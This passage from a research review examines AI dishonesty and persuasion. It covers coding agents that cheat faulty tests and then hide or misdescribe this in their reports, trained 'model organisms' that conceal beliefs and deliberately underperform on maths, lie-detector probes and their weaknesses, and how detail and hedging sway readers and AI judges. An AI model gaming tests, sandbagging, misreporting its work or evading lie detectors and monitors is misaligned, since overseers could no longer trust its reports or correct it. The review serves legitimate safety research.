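| Model | Attempts with cheating | Reasoning recognised the conflict | Report explained it clearly | Report presented the code as following the specification | Recognised but not disclosed |
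|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 88% | 18% | 15% | 31% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 99% | 36% | 14% | 19% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 100% | 29% | 13% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 100% | 0% | 53% | 82% |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 100% | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| All five | 467 | 97% | 30% | 22% | 34% |

Two language models judged the reasoning and the reports, and a label counted only if both assigned it. They agreed well, with a κ of 0.80 on whether the reasoning recognised the conflict and 0.77 on what the report disclosed. But no human checked the labels, and one of the judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, assessed its own attempts. Ozer and Nti designed this part of the analysis after reading the transcripts. They saw only summaries of the reasoning from GPT-5.6 and Gemini, so those two models may have recognised the conflict, or considered getting caught, more often than reported.

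Some of the misleading reports were full of accurate detail. In one task, a test wrongly expected 100°C to convert to 210°F instead of 212°F. In its reasoning, GPT-5.6 considered a workaround that "feels like cheating", but its report described the program as preserving the tests' "explicit 100°C calibration expectation (210°F)" and added that all five tests passed. A correct program would have failed one test, so passing all five showed that this one was wrong, but only a reader who knew about the faulty test could have told.

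Leaving the conflict out of a report is not a lie under either definition, because it involves no false statement. The 101 reports that presented rule-breaking code as following the specification come closer to lying, but an agent might have decided that the tests overrode the specification. One DeepSeek agent called the tests "the source of truth" in its reasoning. When Ozer and Nti told the agents that the specification took priority and that they should report any conflict, none of the seven models cheated in 280 further attempts. Unclear instructions therefore explain much of the cheating, but they explain less of the concealment, since in 34% of the cheating attempts the agent described its approach in its reasoning as a hack, hardcoding or cheating.

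Written reasoning is also imperfect evidence of what a model believes, because it may not reflect the calculation that produced the answer. Ozer and Nti cite earlier research in which models learned to hide their cheating from a monitor that read their reasoning. If a belief appears in the reasoning, that is good evidence that the model holds it, but its absence is only weak evidence that the model doesn't.

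### Training a model with a known secret

Researchers can also train a model to hold a belief and deny it. They call such a model a model organism. The training may not produce a liar, because a model that has learned to call the sky green may now believe it, or may say it without any sense that it is false. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of published model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. One model, trained to believe that every user was a woman, still assumed the user was a man in 23% of new situations.

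The researchers therefore built 13 models of their own from two versions of Qwen, with seven kinds of secret. Some invented academic citations, some deliberately did badly on maths questions in English, and some held a fixed belief about the user's gender. The researchers kept only training examples in which the model stated the belief in its reasoning and concealed it in its reply. They then tested the gender and maths models on unfamiliar tasks that drew on the secret indirectly. For example, a model that believed the user was a woman should use the feminine adjective "contente" when translating "I was very pleased with the trip" into French. The gender models used their secret in 60% of such cases for one version of Qwen and 78% for the other. On 94% of new maths questions, the maths models reasoned about underperforming.

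These tests make a reflex less likely, but the selection is circular. Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says means detecting a lie, so the collection can contain only lies that some method already detects. It would exclude a model that hid its belief in both its answers and its reasoning.

### How well detectors find lies

Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors. A judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, read the model's reasoning and its reply. The Apollo probe, named after the organisation that developed the method, used the model's activations as the model wrote its reply. A new probe, called Did-You-Lie, used the activations as the model answered a follow-up question about whether it had lied. The last detector looked for a pattern in the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions.

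They first tried the four detectors on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Prompts told or encouraged each model to lie about trivia that it had answered correctly under a neutral prompt. All four tended to do better on more capable models. The next table compares their scores on these prompted lies and on the trained ones for the two versions of Qwen. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.50.

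| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reading the reasoning | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, leads partly because the researchers selected trained models that stated their beliefs in their reasoning. On prompted lies, it scored only 0.52 to 0.60 for Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models, which do not write out reasoning before they answer. It could presumably recognize many of their trivia answers as wrong, but without the reasoning it apparently had little basis for telling lies from mistakes. A person reading the same replies would have the same difficulty.

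Passing the best probe is also only weak evidence that an answer is not a trained lie. The researchers set the probe's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary responses. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of honest answers here, a balanced accuracy of 0.65 would mean that it caught about 31% of the lies. Then 99% of honest answers and 69% of lies would pass, so passing would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4.

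Probes can fail because they respond to something that only accompanies lying in the examples used to build them. Huan and colleagues found that switching off 12 of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B, the components that move information between tokens, reduced lies on request to about the ordinary rate of error. But obeying an instruction to lie may involve different computation from keeping a secret learned in training. The Apollo probe performed at chance on the gender secret even when the secret came from a prompt, whereas the Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version and lost accuracy only when the secret was learned in training.

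Published scores for such probes can also be unreliable. Cooney and colleagues found an apparent error in how the Apollo probe's developers set its threshold, and correcting it cut the share of lies caught in one test from 96% to 73%.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot justify high confidence about a model's beliefs, such as 95% confidence that it has no hidden goal. A weak detector could still help investigators decide where to look. The results for trained lies come from two closely related models that were not trained to evade the detectors, so a model under pressure to hide its lies might be harder to catch.

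### False professions of ignorance

A model can lie by claiming ignorance or inability. The gender models reasoned that they knew the user's gender, then replied that they had no information about it. The maths models made deliberate mistakes and denied holding back. Wang and colleagues' model with the coded instructions followed them but claimed not to be aware of any. Researchers trained all these models to lie, so the tests show that such claims can be false, but not how often ordinary models make false ones.

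False claims of ignorance are hard to expose. A reader can check a false date against a record, but has nothing to look up when a model outputs "I don't have that information." Repeated sampling doesn't help, because a model that has the information can give the same denial every time, just as a model without it would. The evidence has to come from a different task that requires the withheld information, such as the French translation. Human liars often avoid admitting gaps in their knowledge for fear of looking suspicious, but training can make a model produce such admissions as readily as any other output.

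Models also confess to things they have not done. Llama 3.3 70B, with no special training, answered "yes" when Cooney and colleagues asked whether it had a hidden objective. They also asked about four behaviours it had not been trained to show, including inventing citations. It falsely admitted to each behaviour in 17.5% to 20% of the questions about that behaviour, while the two versions of Qwen did so in at most 2.5%. These false confessions are probably failures of self-knowledge rather than lies.

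Admissions of error can also be only loosely related to actual errors. When Wang and colleagues had the password model continue its own conversations without the password, its output included an admission of error in 77% of cases where its solution was wrong and 40% of cases where it was right. An admission therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.9 as evidence of a wrong solution.

### The missing comparison

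No published study appears to compare the amount of detail or hedging in a model's lies, honest errors and true statements. Huan and colleagues distinguish lying from hallucination by correctness and internal activity, not by wording. Cooney and colleagues compare lies with honest answers but leave out honest errors. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) counts hedges, but it compares human and machine persuaders rather than lies and mistakes. It found that people used about 40% more hedges than language models did when giving advice.

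Researchers would need to compare true statements, lies and honest errors, because the last two are both usually false. If lies contained fewer hedges than true statements, the difference might be due to dishonesty or just to falsehood, and only a comparison with honest errors could separate the two. The researchers would also need to match the questions and the length of the answers, and to establish what the model believes by a method that does not depend on the wording of its answers.

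Hedging could well be less useful for detecting lies than for detecting honest mistakes. A model that has learned that a bridge opened on 12 March has no uncertainty about the date to express when it lies and writes 14 April. Suppose it hedges 25% of its honest errors, 11% of its lies and 11% of its true statements. Its hedges would then help a reader find the honest errors but not tell lies from true statements.

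## How readers and AI judges respond to detail and hedging

Detail and hedging should seldom change a reader's belief in an answer by much. At a likelihood ratio of 1.2, the absence of a hedge should raise belief in a factual answer from 70% to about 74%. If people respond to detail or confident wording more strongly than that, a model can gain their trust without being right more often.

### More claims, more persuasion

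The largest experiments on detail concern political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 UK adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a language model, and rated it again. In more than 91,000 conversations, the models argued for a set position using one of eight randomly assigned strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to moral values, or giving plenty of facts and evidence. Giving facts and evidence moved opinions most, by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be as persuasive as it could.

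The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation, mostly using GPT-4o, whose counts agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Strategies that produced more claims also moved opinions further, by about 0.30 points for each extra claim (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.38). This is a correlation, because the researchers randomised the strategy and not the number of claims, and an instruction to give evidence may change an argument in other ways too.

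Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. A model with web search rated 81% of all claims as more accurate than inaccurate, but this share dropped when the most persuasive models followed the instruction to use facts and evidence.

| Model | Accurate claims, told to use facts and evidence | Accurate claims, other strategies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second study | 56% | 70% |
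| GPT-4.5, third study | 72% | 82% |

With the same instruction, GPT-4o went from making fewer than 10 claims per conversation to more than 25. Someone talking to it would have seen roughly nine or ten inaccurate claims instead of about two.

Being false doesn't seem to have made the claims more persuasive. When the researchers told a Llama model to use fabricated information, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts. That is a weak test, since the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all conditions, they found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims. The drop in accuracy was probably a side effect of making more claims.

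### Whether readers notice false claims

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders ranging from ordinary members of the public to world champion debaters. The AI systems were more persuasive than every group. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and about 55 words per message, its claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. The limits also made its messages shorter and slower, but in a statistical model that included both the number of claims and the number of words, persuasion was more closely related to the number of claims.

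The researchers also compared average persuasion across 13 groups of conversations. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation between groups, and the number of *accurate* claims for 75%. This alone is weak evidence that accuracy doesn't matter, since there are only 13 averages and the two counts tend to rise and fall together. But other results from the same experiments also suggest it. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and with people's feeling that they had learned a lot. The share of inaccurate claims a persuader made had almost no relation to whether people thought it had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05).

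People in these conversations evidently gave false claims at least as much weight as true ones. Whether they gave detail too much weight is less clear. A larger number of claims may be more persuasive because each adds a little to the case, because one of them is more likely to appeal to the listener, or because people take the number itself as a sign that the case is strong. Detail acts as a signal only in the last explanation, and Hackenburg and colleagues say their data cannot separate the three.

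The results also come from paid participants talking to a system instructed to persuade them. People can change their opinions on a political question without deciding whether any particular fact is true. Among participants who answered again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

### Citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Each person saw answers with zero, one or five citations. Some people got links to relevant web pages, and others got links taken at random from other participants' questions.

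| Citations per answer | Average trust |
|---|---|
| None | 7.73 |
| One | 8.10 |
| Five | 8.17 |

One citation raised trust slightly, by 0.37 points, or about 0.16 standard deviations. Trust did not differ significantly between answers with one citation and answers with five. The citations played no part in producing the answers, because the software searched for web pages only after ChatGPT had written its reply. The researchers also assigned them at random, so the presence of a citation alone was not evidence that an answer was right and did not justify the added trust.

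Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers with random citations 0.27 points less than answers with relevant ones. They also conclude that even random citations raised trust compared with none, but their evidence for this is weak. In their statistical model, adding a random citation raised trust by only about 0.13 points. Among answers whose random citations people had checked, average trust was 7.55, no higher than for answers without citations. The researchers also analyzed each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

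Participants checked citations on fewer than 10% of the answers that had them, and checking meant only hovering over a citation number to see the web address. People shown five citations were more likely to check at least one (59 of 101) than people shown a single citation (24 of 96). People also gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked, perhaps because they check what they already doubt. Invented citations would therefore often go unnoticed, although the experiment used real web pages and did not test this.

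### Detail and confidence together

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, varied detail and confidence separately. In their study, 304 people in the United States rated a series of factual claims and opinions, each before and after reading an AI response. A response with little detail had one citation and one key fact, while a detailed one had at least two of each and at least two statistics. The wording was hedged ("might"), neutral or emphatic ("undoubtedly"). Each person saw all six combinations of detail and confidence.

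The table shows the estimated effects. A "switch" means the person changed sides, and the last column measures movement towards the AI's position on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Change in the response | Odds of a switch | Movement towards the AI |
|---|---|---|
| More detail | 2.4 times as high | +3.7 points |
| Neutral instead of hedged | 2.1 times as high | +5.8 points |
| Emphatic instead of hedged | No significant change | +3.4 points |

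The table shows the effect of detail for hedged responses and the effects of wording for responses with little detail. The researchers found no significant interaction between detail and wording, so the effects may be similar in the other conditions. The most persuasive response was detailed and neutral in tone. The researchers' language model used neutral wording by default, much as the models in earlier experiments rarely hedged unless instructed to.

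People therefore responded to hedges in a sensible direction, but they may have responded too little. If hedges were as informative as the rates in *Wrong with Confidence* suggest, a reader who started with 70% belief in an answer should end up more than 20 points less confident in a hedged version than in an unhedged one. In this experiment, the average difference between hedged and neutral responses was only 5 points. The comparison is rough because half of the items were opinions and people could draw on their own knowledge.

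The AI was right about every factual claim, so the experiment cannot show whether hedges helped people avoid errors. Anyone who discounted a hedged answer about one of those claims was making a mistake. Participants' accuracy on the claims rose from 63% to 80% after they read the AI's responses. Hedged responses also made people more likely to move away from the AI's position (22.7% of cases, compared with 17.6% for neutral wording). The experiment shows that detail makes a true answer more convincing, but it did not test false ones.

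Hedges seem more useful when the model may be wrong. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which cues such as "I'm not sure" made people more likely to check the information themselves. Wu and colleagues also cite an experiment in which first-person doubt ("I'm not sure, but...") reduced people's reliance on incorrect answers. These benefits depend on the model hedging its wrong answers more often than its correct ones.

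In the persuasion experiments of 2026, hedging did not explain why AI was more persuasive than humans. The AI systems hedged less than the human persuaders, but they also used fewer emphatic words, and adjusting for both did not reduce their advantage. Confident wording may matter more in a short answer to one question than in a long argument with dozens of claims.

### General disclaimers

Unlike a hedge, a general disclaimer, such as a line under every answer warning that it may be inaccurate, doesn't show which claims are doubtful. It might still make a system seem candid, and Todkar (2026) argues in *The Transparency Trap* that disclaimers can raise trust for this reason. One of the participants Todkar quotes wrote that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence.

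The evidence for a general effect is very weak. The study had only 52 participants, who gave 378 sets of ratings across 24 conditions, and where the disclaimer was placed had no significant effect on how much they said it influenced them. That measure is doubtful because, on a scale of 1 to 5, people who had seen no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 on average, almost as high as the 3.40 for the most influential version. The study shows that some people may read a disclaimer as a sign of honesty, but not that disclaimers raise confidence on average.

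This is consistent with the finding that hedges make people check more. A warning under every answer, unlike a hedge on a single claim, gives readers no reason to check one answer rather than another, and they may soon stop reading it.

### Whether experience corrects misplaced trust

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn from experience which answers to trust. Participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser. Some advisers had argued for the right answer every time, and others for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, advisers with a record of being right persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for those with a record of being wrong.

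Without that feedback, talking at length to the consistently wrong adviser was not enough to expose it. It persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the consistently right adviser, and Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive.

The experiments varied the adviser's reliability, not its details or hedges, so they provide only indirect evidence about these signals. Still, readers would seem to need the same feedback to learn that a model's exact figures are often wrong. A programmer gets some feedback when her code fails to run, but someone who asks about the history of a bridge usually gets none.

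### AI judges

Developers also use language models to judge text, partly because hiring people to read thousands of answers is slow and expensive. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, had three models decide whether people's statements were truthful and explain each decision. The table shows how often a model was right when its explanation mentioned specific detail, with the number of cases in brackets. About half of the statements in each collection were truthful, so guessing would be right about half the time.

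| Statements | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courtroom testimony | 86% (29) | 76% (25) | 73% (26) |
| Descriptions of people the speaker liked or disliked | 58% (52) | 75% (8) | 62% (21) |
| Hotel reviews | 65% (1,091) | 69% (50) | 59% (80) |

The courtroom results may look better than they are, because the dataset's labels for who lied are based on verdicts. Juries can be wrong, and detail may also sway them.

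The researchers looked more closely at 86 hotel reviews for which Llama's explanation mentioned specificity. Llama rejected all 67 reviews that it considered short on detail, including 13 genuine ones. It accepted the other 19 because they were specific, but 7 of those were fabricated. Llama's mistake was to treat detail as conclusive. Detail was still a useful cue in this sample, since 12 of the 19 accepted reviews were genuine (63%), compared with 25 of all 86 (29%).

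Llama mentioned vagueness when explaining its judgments of 16 statements in which people described others. It called all 16 deceptive, but 11 were true. The speakers were often vague simply because they were talking informally.

These statements came from people, and a model's explanation may not give the real reason for its decision. But research on AI judges of AI-written answers has found related weaknesses. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites an experiment in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both AI and human judges. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites another in which AI judges checking citations accepted claims that the cited passage did not support, even though they had the passage.

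A label can have a similar effect. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), researchers labelled pairs of answers with dates and authors that had nothing to do with the content, then swapped the labels. Judges consistently favoured the answer labelled 2025 over the one labelled 1950, and tended to favour answers attributed to an expert.

Some AI judges also prefer padded responses. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested judges on 50 pairs of responses, in which one response was a longer, more elaborate version of the other with no new facts. On a scale where 0 means no preference, a Llama judge scored +0.44 in favour of the longer version, while a Claude judge scored −0.12, a slight preference for the shorter one. The bias is evidently not inevitable when a language model is the judge.

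### From judges' preferences to training

A judge's preferences matter more when its grades are used to train a model. Suppose a model names a source in 60% of its true replies and 40% of its false ones, as in the earlier example of likelihood ratios. For each question, it writes several drafts, which are either all true or all false. The judge cannot tell whether the drafts are true, and always picks one that names a source if there is one.

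| Drafts per question | Chosen true replies with a source | Chosen false replies with a source | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 84% | 64% | 1.3 |
| 4 | 97% | 87% | 1.1 |
| 12 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 1.0 |

The replies are no more accurate than before, but almost all of them now name a source, so seeing one no longer helps the reader judge accuracy. Real graders also respond to other qualities, and some check sources, so the effect should be weaker in practice.

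Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of this process in their 2025 persuasion experiments. They trained a reward model, a program that scores replies, to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, a Llama model wrote at least 12 possible replies and the software sent the one with the highest score. Persuasion was 2.3 points higher than in conversations without this selection, and each conversation contained an average of 1.15 more checkable claims. The share of accurate claims was 2.2 percentage points lower.

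This is direct evidence that a grader built from people's reactions can favour replies that make more claims but get a smaller share of them right. It is not yet evidence about ordinary training, because the software only chose among finished replies, whereas post-training changes the model. Developers also usually reward answers that people prefer or find helpful, rather than answers that change their opinions. Still, it is reasonable to infer that the same preference would carry over into a model's behaviour. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* cites a finding that ordinary reward models favour longer responses, which makes this inference more plausible.

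The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference in persuasion to post-training. OpenAI's methods are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether graders' preference for detail contributed. Training on persuasive examples does not always reduce accuracy. When the researchers trained Llama models to imitate more than 9,000 highly persuasive conversations, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 percentage points, but persuasion did not change significantly.

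There is much less evidence that graders reward responses for seeming candid. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, hedged responses changed beliefs the least, so a reward model trained to predict belief change would probably penalize hedging, as would a judge that treats vagueness as a sign of deceit. Both would add to the pressure against admitting uncertainty that comes from tests that give no credit for "I don't know".

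Some of Todkar's participants took disclaimers as a sign of honesty. A grader who took hedges the same way would instead reward hedging. If the grader did not check which claims were actually uncertain, a model could earn the reward by hedging the claims that mattered least. It might invent a cost for the bridge, state it to the nearest pound, and express doubt only about the approach roads. None of these experiments tested whether training produces hedges of this kind.
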